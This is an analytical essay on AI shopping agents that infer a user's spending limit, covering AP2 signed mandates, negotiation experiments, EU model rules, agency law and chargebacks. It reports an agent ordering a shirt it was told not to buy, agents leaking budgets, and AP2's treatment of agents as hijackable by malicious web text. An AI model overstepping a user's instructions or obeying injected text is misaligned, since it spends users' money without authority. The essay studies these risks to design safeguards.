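The shopper may have no good answer to an open question about price, but discussing examples with her can help. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that does this for judgements about how an AI agent should behave. A person comments on a few examples of the agent's behaviour. A language model then guesses which features mattered to her and suggests others, and she says whether they matter and why. Finally, she answers a question about the example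 for which her judgement is hardest to predict.

In one study, 21 people judged whether a character in an apple-gathering game behaved respectfully. The system predicted their judgements of new examples with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective dialogue. In the other study, nine people judged moral dilemmas for driverless cars, and accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. More examples can sometimes improve predictions more than further conversation does. For the driverless cars, a simple statistical model reached 79% after learning from 30 of each person's judgements.

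The dialogue may also have changed the preferences it was meant to find. Several participants in the first study revised their idea of respect after the system suggested something new. They judged the test examples after the conversation, so the system's predictions may have improved partly because it had influenced their answers. Blair and colleagues regard such revision as useful, and it may be, since people often work out what they want by thinking about cases. But a shopping agent that keeps asking whether comfort on long flights matters may talk its user into a more expensive pair.

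Neither study involved purchases, and the conversations lasted 16 and 18 minutes on average. At $20 an hour, 16 minutes of the shopper's time is worth about $5, which is a lot for choosing one pair of headphones. A conversation that long would make more sense for setting rules for a year of shopping. For a single purchase, the agent could use just one step, such as asking whether she paid $150 because that pair blocked out noise.

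### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose again that the shopper's true limit is either $130 or $190, so that paying $165 costs her $35 or gains her $25. Let q be the probability that it is $190, k the cost to her of being interrupted, and r the chance that she approves the offer even though her limit is $130. If she always approves when her limit is $190, and the offer stays open, the expected value of asking is

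25q − 35(1 − q)r − k.

Here q is 50% and k is $1. People in Yan's study spent nine seconds on a request, which is worth about five cents at $20 an hour, so nearly all of that dollar is for the nuisance. The table uses 40% and 67% for r, the lowest and highest approval rates in the study. These values are only illustrations, since not all those approvals were mistakes. The last column assumes that she always returns an unwanted pair, which costs her $10 instead of $35.

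| What the agent does | Final sale | Returnable |
|---|---|---|
| Buys without asking | −$5.00 | $7.50 |
| Refuses without asking | $0 | $0 |
| Asks, and she never approves by mistake | $11.50 | $11.50 |
| Asks, with 40% mistaken approvals | $4.50 | $9.50 |
| Asks, with 67% mistaken approvals | −$0.23 | $8.15 |

On a final sale, the benefit of asking depends heavily on how carefully the user answers. If she approves two out of three offers that she ought to refuse, the agent might as well refuse without asking. If she approves 40% of them, asking is better than refusing unless the offer has more than an 82% chance of lapsing before she replies. The threshold is that high because a lapsed offer leaves her no worse off than a refusal, apart from the interruption. When she can return the purchase, her mistakes matter much less, and so does whether the agent asks.

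A purchase a tenth of the size has a possible gain of $2.50 and a possible loss of $3.50, but the interruption still costs her a dollar. With 40% mistaken approvals, asking about a final sale of this size leaves her 45 cents worse off on average than refusing. But if one question sets a ceiling for twenty such purchases, the interruption costs five cents per purchase, and asking leaves her about 50 cents better off on each. Asking fewer questions about small purchases may also keep her attentive to large ones. If frequent trivial requests raised her rate of mistaken approvals from 40% to 67%, asking about the $165 final sale would no longer be better than refusing.

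These calculations don't account for the autonomy argument. Buying a returnable pair without asking averages $7.50, but if the shopper hasn't authorised the purchase, the agent still has to ask her or pass up the offer.

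## Signed spending limits in the Agent Payments Protocol

The seller and the shopper's card company don't see her tell her agent that it may pay $165. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for giving them evidence that she did. Google announced the protocol in September 2025. In April 2026, Google released the current version, 0.2, and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for passkeys, which replace passwords.

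### Checkout and payment mandates

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines two kinds of mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either kind can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to arrange, and a closed one authorises a single finished order.

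| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Open form | Acceptable products, quantities and merchants | Price range, total budget, allowed payees and cards, dates, repeat payments |
| Closed form | One order, as the merchant signed it | One amount, payee and card |
| Who checks it | The merchant | The credential provider, the card network and the merchant's payment processor |

The credential provider is the service that releases the means of payment, such as a digital wallet.

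The agent writes the contents of both mandates but can't approve them for the user. She approves them on a screen run by ordinary software with no language model, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a trusted surface. The trusted surface shows her the contents, asks her to confirm, for example with a fingerprint, and creates the signed mandate. AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker because it assumes that nobody can reliably stop malicious text on a web page from hijacking a language model.

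AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two signing arrangements. In one, the trusted surface signs with a credential that an outside issuer gave the user. In the other, the agent's provider signs with its own key after the user consents.

The built-in conditions in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* let a user restrict merchants and products but not return terms, so she can't allow returnable items while ruling out final sales. Developers can define new conditions, such as "returnable only", but a company that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed. The new rule would therefore block some purchases of returnable items rather than let final sales through.

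### The $165 offer with the shopper present

In the direct mode, the user approves the final purchase. The seller's system first signs a checkout that lists the headphones and the $165 price. The agent puts this checkout into a closed checkout mandate and drafts a closed payment mandate for the same amount. Both mandates contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the checkout.

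The shopper sees the purchase on the trusted surface and approves it. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this order. The merchant checks that the order is the one she approved, takes the payment and sends back a signed receipt. The payment processor also sends a signed receipt.

She signed for this pair at $165 and did not set a spending ceiling. The agent's estimate of her limit affected only whether she saw the offer. If the agent had inferred a limit of $120 and rejected the offer, she would have had nothing to sign, and no mandate would show that she missed a deal she might have wanted.

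### The same offer while she is on a plane

In AP2's autonomous mode, the user approves conditions and the agent buys later. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back its interpretation of her request, and the user must confirm that it may make the purchase without her.

Suppose she approves one model of headphones, from either of two sellers, for up to $170, until noon tomorrow. The open payment mandate records the ceiling as 17000, because AP2 amounts are in cents. The mandate also contains the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it. The open checkout mandate lists particular products, so she has to choose a model before she boards. A merchant that gets a vaguer request can require her to come back and confirm.

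When the seller offers $165, the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The merchant checks the product and the seller's name. The credential provider checks that the price is within the user's $170 limit and releases the payment. If the user had approved only $130, the credential provider would have to refuse, and the agent would need her to approve the final order directly.

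An open mandate is a standing authorization that other companies can enforce. A hijacked agent still can't use this mandate to pay more than $170. AP2 also supports a total budget for repeated payments, which would suit a user who wants to approve twenty small purchases at once.

But these checks only test whether the price is within the range. In the documentation's example, the user approves up to $200 and the agent buys a pair of trainers for $199. The mandates would be just as valid if the same shoes were on sale elsewhere for $120.

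### Who chose the number

One of AP2's stated principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", which rules out a payment based only on an agent's guess about what the user wants. The agent can still guess a spending limit, fill it in and ask the user to sign, because the specification leaves open how the agent works out its task.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives the price range four fields: the type of condition, the currency, a maximum and an optional minimum. None of them records where the maximum came from. The entry is 17000 whether the shopper types $170, accepts the $170 that the agent calculated from her old orders, or lowers the agent's suggestion of $190 to $170. Lowering a suggestion would be much better evidence than accepting one unchanged that she had thought about the figure.

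In all three cases, a valid signature is evidence that she approved a maximum of $170. Once she approves that figure, it is no longer an inferred limit, and the agent has the permission it lacked before. The signature doesn't show that she would have named $170 herself, that the suggestion didn't lead her to accept a higher limit, or that she read the screen carefully.

The signature is weaker evidence when the agent's provider signs for her, because it then shows only that the provider vouches for her consent. If she later disputes a pre-filled limit, the main evidence against her comes from the company whose agent proposed it. AP2 requires the provider to keep its signing key inaccessible to the agent, so the agent shouldn't be able to approve its own limit. This requirement doesn't establish how the screen presented the limit or whether she could easily change it.

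The missing origin also means that an agent learning from her old mandates can't tell the limits she set herself from suggestions she accepted.

A developer could fix this by adding an entry that records whether the user typed the figure, changed a suggested one or accepted a suggestion unchanged. The trusted surface should write the entry, because it can detect what she typed and the agent is untrusted under AP2. It would be simpler to leave the box empty until she enters a figure.

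### Records that don't reach back to the task

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a more basic gap in the evidence about agents' purchases. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's records contain the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All of these records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task the user gave.

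An agent can buy something the user told it not to buy because the user may have given it access to a shopping account weeks earlier. That access still works at the checkout, but the retailer can't see the instruction not to buy, which stays inside the provider's system. Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into limits that the user approves, and that the retailer check those limits before completing the order. Every company involved would also store the same reference number for the task.

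Luitel credits AP2 with meeting some of these requirements. AP2 should prevent the shirt order if the merchant requires a mandate, because the user never signed one. A merchant that accepts the agent's existing login without a mandate would still send the shirt. Luitel also notes that AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep records or how anyone can retrieve them. The specification expressly leaves retention and retrieval out of scope.

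Part of the gap remains for a pre-filled ceiling even when everyone uses AP2. The mandates link the $165 charge to the $170 limit the shopper signed, but they don't link that limit to anything she asked for. Neither mandate has a defined field for her original words, and AP2 deliberately keeps her conversation with the agent private from the other companies. Luitel proposes that the provider store the original request so that investigators can compare it with the approved limits. If she had written only "buy me some headphones", they would see that her request didn't include the figure, but they would still need to find out whether she had typed it into the form.

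Standards bodies are still working on this kind of evidence. According to the FIDO Alliance (2026), a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing AP2 further, along with Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard created with Google. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 covers how companies define and communicate a user's consent, while Verifiable Intent covers how they prove it. In October, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, was also developing a way for companies in a card payment to find out what a consumer had authorised an agent to do. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange that information today.

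### What a ceiling can give away

Writing down a spending limit can cost the shopper money if the seller finds out what it is. Suppose she would pay up to $170 and the seller would accept $110. A deal at $110 leaves her $60 better off. A seller who knows her limit can hold out for $165, which leaves her only $5 better off.

AP2 gives the user some protection against merchants learning her spending limit, because the limit is in the payment mandate and the merchant is responsible for checking the checkout mandate. But AP2 lets one company play several roles, so a merchant that processes its own payments could also see the limit. By then the merchant has already signed a checkout at a fixed price, so it can't use the limit to raise the price of that sale, but it could use the limit in the next one.

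A more immediate risk is that the agent will reveal the spending limit while bargaining. It knows the limit because it drafts the mandate, and some of the weaker models in Zhu and colleagues' experiments told the seller their budget. A shopper might therefore prefer to describe herself to the agent without stating a limit.

### Descriptions that reveal more than budgets

*When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) compared these two ways of instructing an agent, also using headphones. A buyer's agent talked to a seller's agent for up to four turns about five pairs priced from $50 to $400. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent had a maximum budget and strict orders to keep it secret. In the other half, it had a short description of its user and no budget figure. One description was of a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters", and another was of a serious audiophile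 with an expensive system at home.

The researchers had assigned each description a willingness to pay, from $50 for the student to $500 for the audiophile, and the secret budgets were the same six amounts. A third agent then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

| Actual budget or assigned willingness to pay | Average estimate from a description | Average estimate from a secret budget |
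|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

With descriptions, the estimate rose by about $100 for every $100 increase in willingness to pay (a slope of 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.05). With secret budgets, it rose by only $21 (0.21, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.26), so a seller reading those conversations could barely tell a buyer with $300 from one with $500. The average error was $48 for descriptions and $92 for secret budgets.

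Alavi and Nozari call the cause "role coherence", meaning that an agent shops as the person it represents would. Neither agent broke an instruction, but the student's questioned whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's asked about technical details and didn't object to the highest price.

They checked whether the estimates relied on obvious clues. When they rewrote the descriptions without any words about money, the slope fell to 0.85. When they kept the original descriptions but removed references to the buyer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations, the slope was 0.93. Some hints about price remained after the second edit, such as a request for something "reasonably priced", but a seller would hear those too.

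Only the agents with budgets were told to keep anything secret, so comparing the two slopes doesn't separate the effect of having a budget from the effect of being told to hide it. Alavi and Nozari argue that prompt instructions can't stop the leak from descriptions, but they didn't test an agent told to hide its user's means. They also gave no agent both a description and a budget, though many real users would provide both.

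No real buyers took part, either. The researchers chose the $500 figure for the audiophile themselves, so the estimates show that the third agent agreed with them about what such a person would pay. All the agents ran on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which may make them unusually good at interpreting one another's messages. The seller's agent had instructions to be honest and not to bring up budgets, so a pushier seller might have got more information from the agents that had information to hide.

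Still, the results are a reason not to omit a ceiling for the sake of secrecy. An agent that works from the shopper's order history has detailed information about how she shops, and its questions to the seller may reveal some of it even without a ceiling. The signed $170 limit at least stops the payment from going higher, however much the seller learns.

Alavi and Nozari propose several defences, none of which they tested. One is an intermediary that turns the user's description into a generic request before the seller's side sees it, but the agent then gets less help finding a pair that suits her. AP2's separation of bargaining from payment suggests another approach. One part of the app could draft the mandate with its $170 ceiling, and the agent that bargains could receive only a lower target, such as $140. The agent then couldn't reveal the ceiling, but it would have to come back to the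 app before accepting $165.

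## Legal rules on authority and confirmation

If the shopper signed a $170 ceiling before her flight, the AP2 mandate is good evidence that her agent could pay $165. If she never approved a figure and the agent relied on its own estimate, someone has to decide whether she owes the seller money. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) notes that EU consumer law offers little specific guidance on how the consumer, the agent's provider and the seller should share the loss when an agent does something its user didn't authorise. The European Law Institute, a non-profit that works on legal reform, has proposed rules for such cases. Common-law countries, including the US and the UK, also have much older law on people who act for others.

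### Confirming or objecting before the contract

The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) describes 25 articles on "digital assistants", AI applications that consumers use to make contracts. The articles, which the institute's fellows adopted in April 2025, are proposals that the institute hopes legislators will draw on.

The rules treat each purchase as involving two contracts, one between the consumer and the company that supplies the assistant, and one between the consumer and the seller. The shopper could therefore owe the seller $165 and also have a contract claim against the assistant's supplier.

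Article 6 of the European Law Institute's DACC model rules is meant to keep the consumer in control. According to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), suppliers must use a confirmation model or an objection model, or let consumers opt out entirely. A confirmation model prevents the assistant from making the contract until the consumer approves it, while an objection model lets the assistant go ahead unless the consumer stops it.

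The two models differ in what happens when the user does not reply. Suppose the seller's offer ends at midnight and the agent messages the shopper at 11.40 p.m., when she is asleep. Under a confirmation model the agent does not buy the headphones, but under an objection model it does, and she owes $165. An objection model therefore gives her little protection against a wrong estimate of her limit unless the message includes the price and reaches her when she is likely to read it.

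The institute's account of Article 6 is unclear about what a consumer opts out of. If she gives up the chance to check each contract, opting out resembles giving the assistant a standing authorization, without settling how much it may spend. If she stops the assistant from making contracts at all, she makes every decision herself.

Under Article 8(2) of the EU's *Consumer Rights Directive (CRD)*, an online seller must make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges her obligation to pay, usually by clicking a button that states the obligation clearly. Otherwise, the order doesn't bind her. Busch considers it unclear whether an AI agent can give this acknowledgement or whether the consumer must confirm separately. If the agent can click the button, the click only repeats the agent's decision and isn't evidence that the consumer approved the price.

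Busch suggests that the law may need to clarify that an agent can acknowledge payment, and may also need to require fresh human confirmation above a certain value or for certain products. A $100 threshold would have stopped the headphone purchase until the shopper approved it. But such a threshold doesn't account for where the agent's limit came from. The agent would have to ask again about a $165 pair even after the shopper had approved a $170 ceiling, yet it could make a $90 purchase based entirely on a guess without asking.

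### An agent that earns from the sale

The supplier of an agent may gain from a high estimate of the user's limit. If it receives a 5% commission on completed sales, for example, it earns $8.25 when the agent accepts a price of $165 and nothing when the agent refuses. The supplier can earn the commission more often, without deceiving anyone, by having the agent estimate the user's limit as the highest price she ever paid rather than the highest price she paid on a calm day.

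Article 12 of the Model Rules would require suppliers to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and Article 15 would require them to warn users about problematic trading partners they become aware of. The shopper would learn from the disclosure that her agent's supplier profits from purchases, but she still couldn't tell whether its estimate was too high. Busch therefore also raises the possibility of "loyalty by design" obligations, which would govern how suppliers build their agents. The Daily Perspective's *UK Regulator Warns AI Agents May Exploit Consumers, Not Protect Them* (2026) reports that Britain's competition regulator raised a similar concern in March, warning that agents could steer consumers towards worse deals that benefit the companies behind them.

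A supplier could reduce the conflict by letting the user choose the rule, or by showing her the highest and lowest limits that her record supports.

### Purchases the user could not have expected

Article 22 of the Model Rules deals with attribution, or treating the assistant's acts as the consumer's own. The European Law Institute explains that the article limits attribution when an assistant departs from reasonable expectations, for example because it malfunctions or goes too far. A shopper would have a strong case against attribution if her agent bought forty pairs of headphones, but a harder one if it paid $165 for one pair, since she has paid more than that herself.

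The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) set a stricter rule in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it designed mainly for business contracts. Under Article 7, the acts of an automated system count as those of the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result does not by itself change this. The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

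*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the institute has not adopted, gives three definitions of what counts as unexpected. The draft is for contracts between businesses, but its definitions show how far the headphone case depends on whether the shopper stated a limit.

| An act is unexpected if it | No limit stated | Limit of $130 given to the agent |
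|---|---|---|
| Falls outside parameters or purposes in the contract between the parties | No, unless that contract limits the price | No, unless that contract includes the $130 |
| Is not one the parties could reasonably expect | Arguable | Arguable, since the seller didn't know of the limit |
| Deviates from parameters or objectives the user set | Probably not | Yes |

The third definition is least helpful to a user who let the agent infer her preferences. If the agent estimates her limit at $120 and then pays $165 because of a software fault, it has exceeded its own estimate but not any figure she set. She would have to argue that it had departed from a broader objective, such as finding good value.

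The draft also offers several rules for what happens after an unexpected act. In one version, the act doesn't bind the user. In another, she can object, and the two sides review what happened and may agree to release her. A third lets her accept the deal but requires her to give prompt notice if she rejects it. In the last, an unexpected purchase binds her unless she objects promptly.

That rule may work for a company whose staff check orders every morning. But consumers often do nothing because they haven't noticed a purchase, and a deadline would most hurt people who delegated their shopping so they could stop checking.

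Limits on attribution also disadvantage sellers. At the institute's webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether it is fair to traders if a deal falls through because the buyer's assistant behaved unpredictably. The headphone seller can't see the shopper's purchase record, so it can't know that $165 is too much for her. The assistant's supplier can more easily prevent the mistake because it designs the rule that sets the limit. But Tang also thought some liability rules might burden suppliers too heavily, and Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that rigid obligations could discourage innovation.

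### What counts as authority in agency law

In the common law of agency, a principal is responsible for a contract that an agent makes with her authority. There are several ways to establish that authority, and past purchases matter differently in each.

An agent has **actual authority** to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by her words and conduct towards it. She doesn't have to state every detail, so this test is less demanding than the moral argument that only an act of approval can authorise a purchase.

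The shopper bought the headphones before she had an agent, so buying them communicated nothing to it. But if she gives the agent her order history and tells it to work out what she would pay, the history becomes part of her instructions. Purchases the agent has already made for her are stronger evidence. If it bought three pairs at about $160 and she paid for each without complaint after seeing the price, it could reasonably believe that she was content with that price.

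Even then, the agent's interpretation has to be reasonable. The shopper's record includes a calm refusal at $140 and a returned pair at $180. A human assistant who knew this and could have sent her a message would struggle to justify going ahead without asking.

If a principal tells an agent to buy something and names no price, a court may conclude that the agent has authority to pay a reasonable one. That price could differ from any estimate of her reservation price, the most she would be willing to pay. If a pair of headphones sells for $165 everywhere, the agent may have had authority to pay that much even though she would have refused to pay more than $140. If other shops sell the same pair for $120, paying $165 would be hard to defend, even if she once paid $180.

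**Apparent authority** protects the other party to a deal when something the principal said or did leads that party to reasonably believe the agent has authority. An agent can't create it just by saying it has permission. Even if the shopper secretly tells her agent to stop at $130, the seller may be able to hold her to $165 if her own conduct led it to think the agent could agree to that price.

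A user's own earlier purchases from a shop don't show that she has delegated anything to software. But if her agent has bought from the shop several times and she has always paid, the seller has more reason to trust its next order. Linking the agent to her shop account might also give the seller some reason to trust it, although she may have given it access only to compare prices, not to buy.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a company dealing with an unregistered customer's agent doesn't know who the customer is, whether she authorised the agent, or what she authorised it to do. The paper compares this with *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian case in which a tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's misstatement of the fare rules. If a customer disowns a deal that her agent accepted, the company is the one that relied on someone else's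 software. The paper proposes a credential that states the scope of the agent's authority, which the company can check before making the deal.

**Ratification** is a principal's approval of an unauthorised deal after it is made. The deal then binds her as though the agent had been authorised from the start. She can ratify it expressly or by behaving as though she approves. Her earlier purchases can't ratify it, though they might help to explain an ambiguous response to it.

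### Why silence is weak approval

Courts have long hesitated to infer agreement from silence. In the English case *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), an uncle offered his nephew £30 15s for a horse and wrote that if he heard no more, he would consider the horse his. The nephew didn't reply, but he told an auctioneer to keep the horse out of a sale. The auctioneer sold it by mistake, and the uncle sued him. The uncle lost because the nephew had never told him that he accepted the offer.

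The court accepted that the nephew had meant his uncle to have the horse at that price. The uncle had guessed correctly, but he had no contract because the nephew had never told him that he agreed. The case is a clear example of a court refusing to treat a correct guess as consent, although it concerned the acceptance of an offer rather than an agent's authority.

Modern law applies the same idea to goods that nobody ordered. Under Article 27 of the EU directive, consumers don't have to pay for unsolicited goods, and not responding doesn't count as consent. US federal law lets people treat unordered merchandise that arrives by post as a gift. A bookseller that sent books based on its predictions, as in Sunstein's example, would have trouble charging customers who had never enrolled. The headphones are harder to treat as unsolicited, because the seller received an order from software the shopper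 had chosen to use.

A court may treat a shopper's silence as ratification if she knows what the agent bought and how much it paid, and would be expected to object if she disagreed. Her silence is much weaker evidence of approval if the confirmation went to an inbox she rarely opens. Ratification generally requires knowledge of the important facts, so an "order complete" message that omits the price or the fact that the sale is final is a poor basis for it.

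Using the headphones is stronger evidence of approval than saying nothing. Someone who reads the receipt and then wears them every day for a month has taken the benefit of the deal, and by doing so has approved that purchase only.

### The dispute over whether software is an agent

All of this assumes that software can be an agent in law. In the traditional view it can't, because an agent is a person with legal duties to the principal. Software is a tool, so a contract made with it is the user's own contract. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human reviewed it. Despite the name, the act defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means.

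Calling the software a tool doesn't necessarily help the user. If the shopper's agent is a tool, the seller can argue that its acceptance was hers, whether or not she authorised $165. If the law treats it like a human agent, she can argue that it exceeded its authority. The tool view therefore needs a further rule, which Article 22 would supply, to protect users from acts they couldn't have expected.

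The institute's Model Rules treat digital assistants as tools. Tang questioned whether this departs from agency theory, since the rules have several agent-like features. The rules attribute an assistant's actions to the user only if the user could reasonably expect them, which does resemble limiting an agent's power to its actual or apparent authority.

A person who exceeds his authority may have to compensate the seller or the principal with his own money. Software has no money, whichever label a court uses, so the claim has to be against the company that supplied it, and the claim's success may depend on that company's terms of service.

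### Cancelling the purchase afterwards

Consumers in the EU can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that they needn't give a reason. For goods, the period normally runs from delivery. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but the buyer usually pays to send the goods back. A seller can't remove this right by calling the sale final.

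The right has many exceptions. It doesn't cover custom-made goods, food that spoils quickly, airline tickets, or hotel rooms and hire cars booked for particular dates. Buyers also can't return some sealed products after opening them if this would create a health or hygiene problem, and a seller of in-ear headphones might try to rely on that exception. The right applies only to purchases from businesses, so it wouldn't help if the agent had bought a used pair from a private seller.

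American law offers much less. The Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days to cancel certain sales made at their home or at a seller's temporary premises, such as a hotel room or a fairground stall. It doesn't cover purchases made entirely online, so the shopper would normally rely on the shop's returns policy.

A right to cancel reduces the loss from a wrong inference about what the user wants, so an agent in Europe would have less reason to ask the user before buying ordinary headphones than one in America.

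Cancelling is still a poor substitute for approval, because the shopper has to notice the purchase, decide against it and post the parcel before the deadline. The gym members who kept paying for months after their last visit suggest that many people wouldn't do this in time. An agent that bought freely and relied on returns would leave its user to check its guesses. Sellers would also have to refund and restock goods that their customers had never chosen.

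Agents may also make the right of withdrawal harder to use. EU law now requires online sellers to provide a withdrawal function on their websites, but Busch points out that agents which deal directly with a seller's systems never encounter it. He suggests an equivalent that software can use. An agent could then cancel a purchase as soon as the shopper said she didn't want it, but this wouldn't help her if she hadn't noticed the purchase.

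### Who pays when she disputes the charge

The shopper may find it easier to complain to her card company than to argue with the seller about agency law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that card networks promise cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorised transactions, subject to conditions. The bank that issued the card generally refunds the customer first. It can then pass the loss to the merchant's side unless the merchant has enough evidence that the payment was properly authorised.

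It is unclear what evidence would be enough when an agent placed the order. Visa added rules for agent purchases in April 2026. According to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, these rules make the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". They also require defined payment instructions, identity checks, an acknowledgement of the cardholder's responsibility and a record of the order confirmation, kept for 120 days.

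These requirements are hard to reconcile with an inferred limit. If the shopper only told the agent to buy headphones, she can say that she never defined a price, and the bank can reply that she accepted responsibility for whatever the agent bought. TinyFish found no place in the public dispute guides for evidence about what a mandate contained or how an agent interpreted its limits. The agent's provider is best able to explain where the $180 estimate came from, but it has no role in authorising or settling the payment, as TinyFish's *Four stories about the same purchase* notes.

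A purchase can also be bad without breaking any limit. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* describes an example from the law firm Goodwin, in which an agent books a flight on the right route, within budget and from an approved seller. The connection gives the passenger only one hour to clear customs and check her bags again. The ticket is useless, even though the payment went through as instructed.

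The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express has gone further than Visa by promising to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network. The promise would be most useful to the shopper if "erroneous" included purchases by an agent that worked as designed but overestimated her limit.

In addition to card-network rules, American law caps a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. The statute defines such use as use by another person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. Card disputes therefore raise the same questions about authority as agency law. If a user gave the agent her card and told it to buy headphones, her bank will argue that it had at least implied authority. If she keeps the headphones, she has also received a benefit. Because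 the statute refers to a "person", a court would have to decide how it applies to software.

### Bills and government plans in late 2026

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The bill grew out of a discussion draft from June, which would let people appoint "custodial user agents" to deal with large online platforms for them. The draft defines such an agent as one that is "expressly authorized by a user" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). This would exclude an agent that nobody had appointed, but a user can expressly appoint an agent without approving any price. The draft would also require agents to act in their users' best interests, but that duty wouldn't settle whether the shopper's noon limit or her midnight limit better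 reflects her interests. It also wouldn't help with a small headphone shop, since the draft concerns large platforms.

The European Commission scheduled its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act for the fourth quarter of 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*. Busch wants the act to settle whether contracts made through AI agents are valid and how a consumer can acknowledge a payment obligation through an agent.

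In a June speech, the Australian Treasury (2026) described a Visa service that lets approved agents buy within spending limits. The speech gave the example of a request for a birthday present for a ten-year-old who likes science and hates tidying her room. The request included no price, so the spending limit would have to come from somewhere else.

### The $165 purchase

Suppose the agent accepts the seller's price of $165 late at night without asking the shopper first. The likely result depends on what she had told the agent. The last column assumes that a legislature has enacted the Model Rules.

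| What the shopper had done | Agency law | ELI Model Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Said only "buy me some headphones" | Disputed; depends on the usual price and on whether the agent should have asked | Possible breach of Article 6; attribution disputed |
| Told the agent to infer her limit from past orders | Authority more likely, if its inference was reasonable | Same duty under Article 6; attribution more likely |
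| Set a limit of $130 | No actual authority, but the seller may claim apparent authority | Stronger case against attribution |
| Approved a ceiling of $170 for this pair | Actual authority | Attribution likely |

In the first case, her best argument is that the record was contradictory and the agent could have sent a message in a few seconds. The seller's best argument is that $165 is an ordinary price for the pair and that she chose to shop through an agent. If she wins, the seller takes back the headphones. If she loses, she can still try to recover from the agent's supplier, perhaps by showing that it set her limit using the rule that earned it the most commission.

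Telling the agent to infer her limit weakens her case but doesn't defeat it. The agent would have to explain why it counted a pair she had returned and disregarded her refusal at $140. If it had shown her the inferred limit of $180 beforehand and she had approved it, the seller and the supplier would be in a much stronger position.

If the shopper set a $130 limit, she has a clear complaint against the supplier, because the agent exceeded it. It is less clear whether she can escape the contract with the seller. If this was the agent's first order from the seller and she had never dealt with the seller about the agent, apparent authority is hard to establish. If she had paid for several of the agent's earlier orders there, the seller may be able to insist on payment.

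Her response in the morning also matters. If she sees the receipt and tells the seller and her bank that she didn't approve the price, she keeps most of her arguments, and in Europe she can usually just cancel. If she instead reads the receipt and uses the headphones for a month, she has probably ratified the purchase, even if the agent had no authority to make it.
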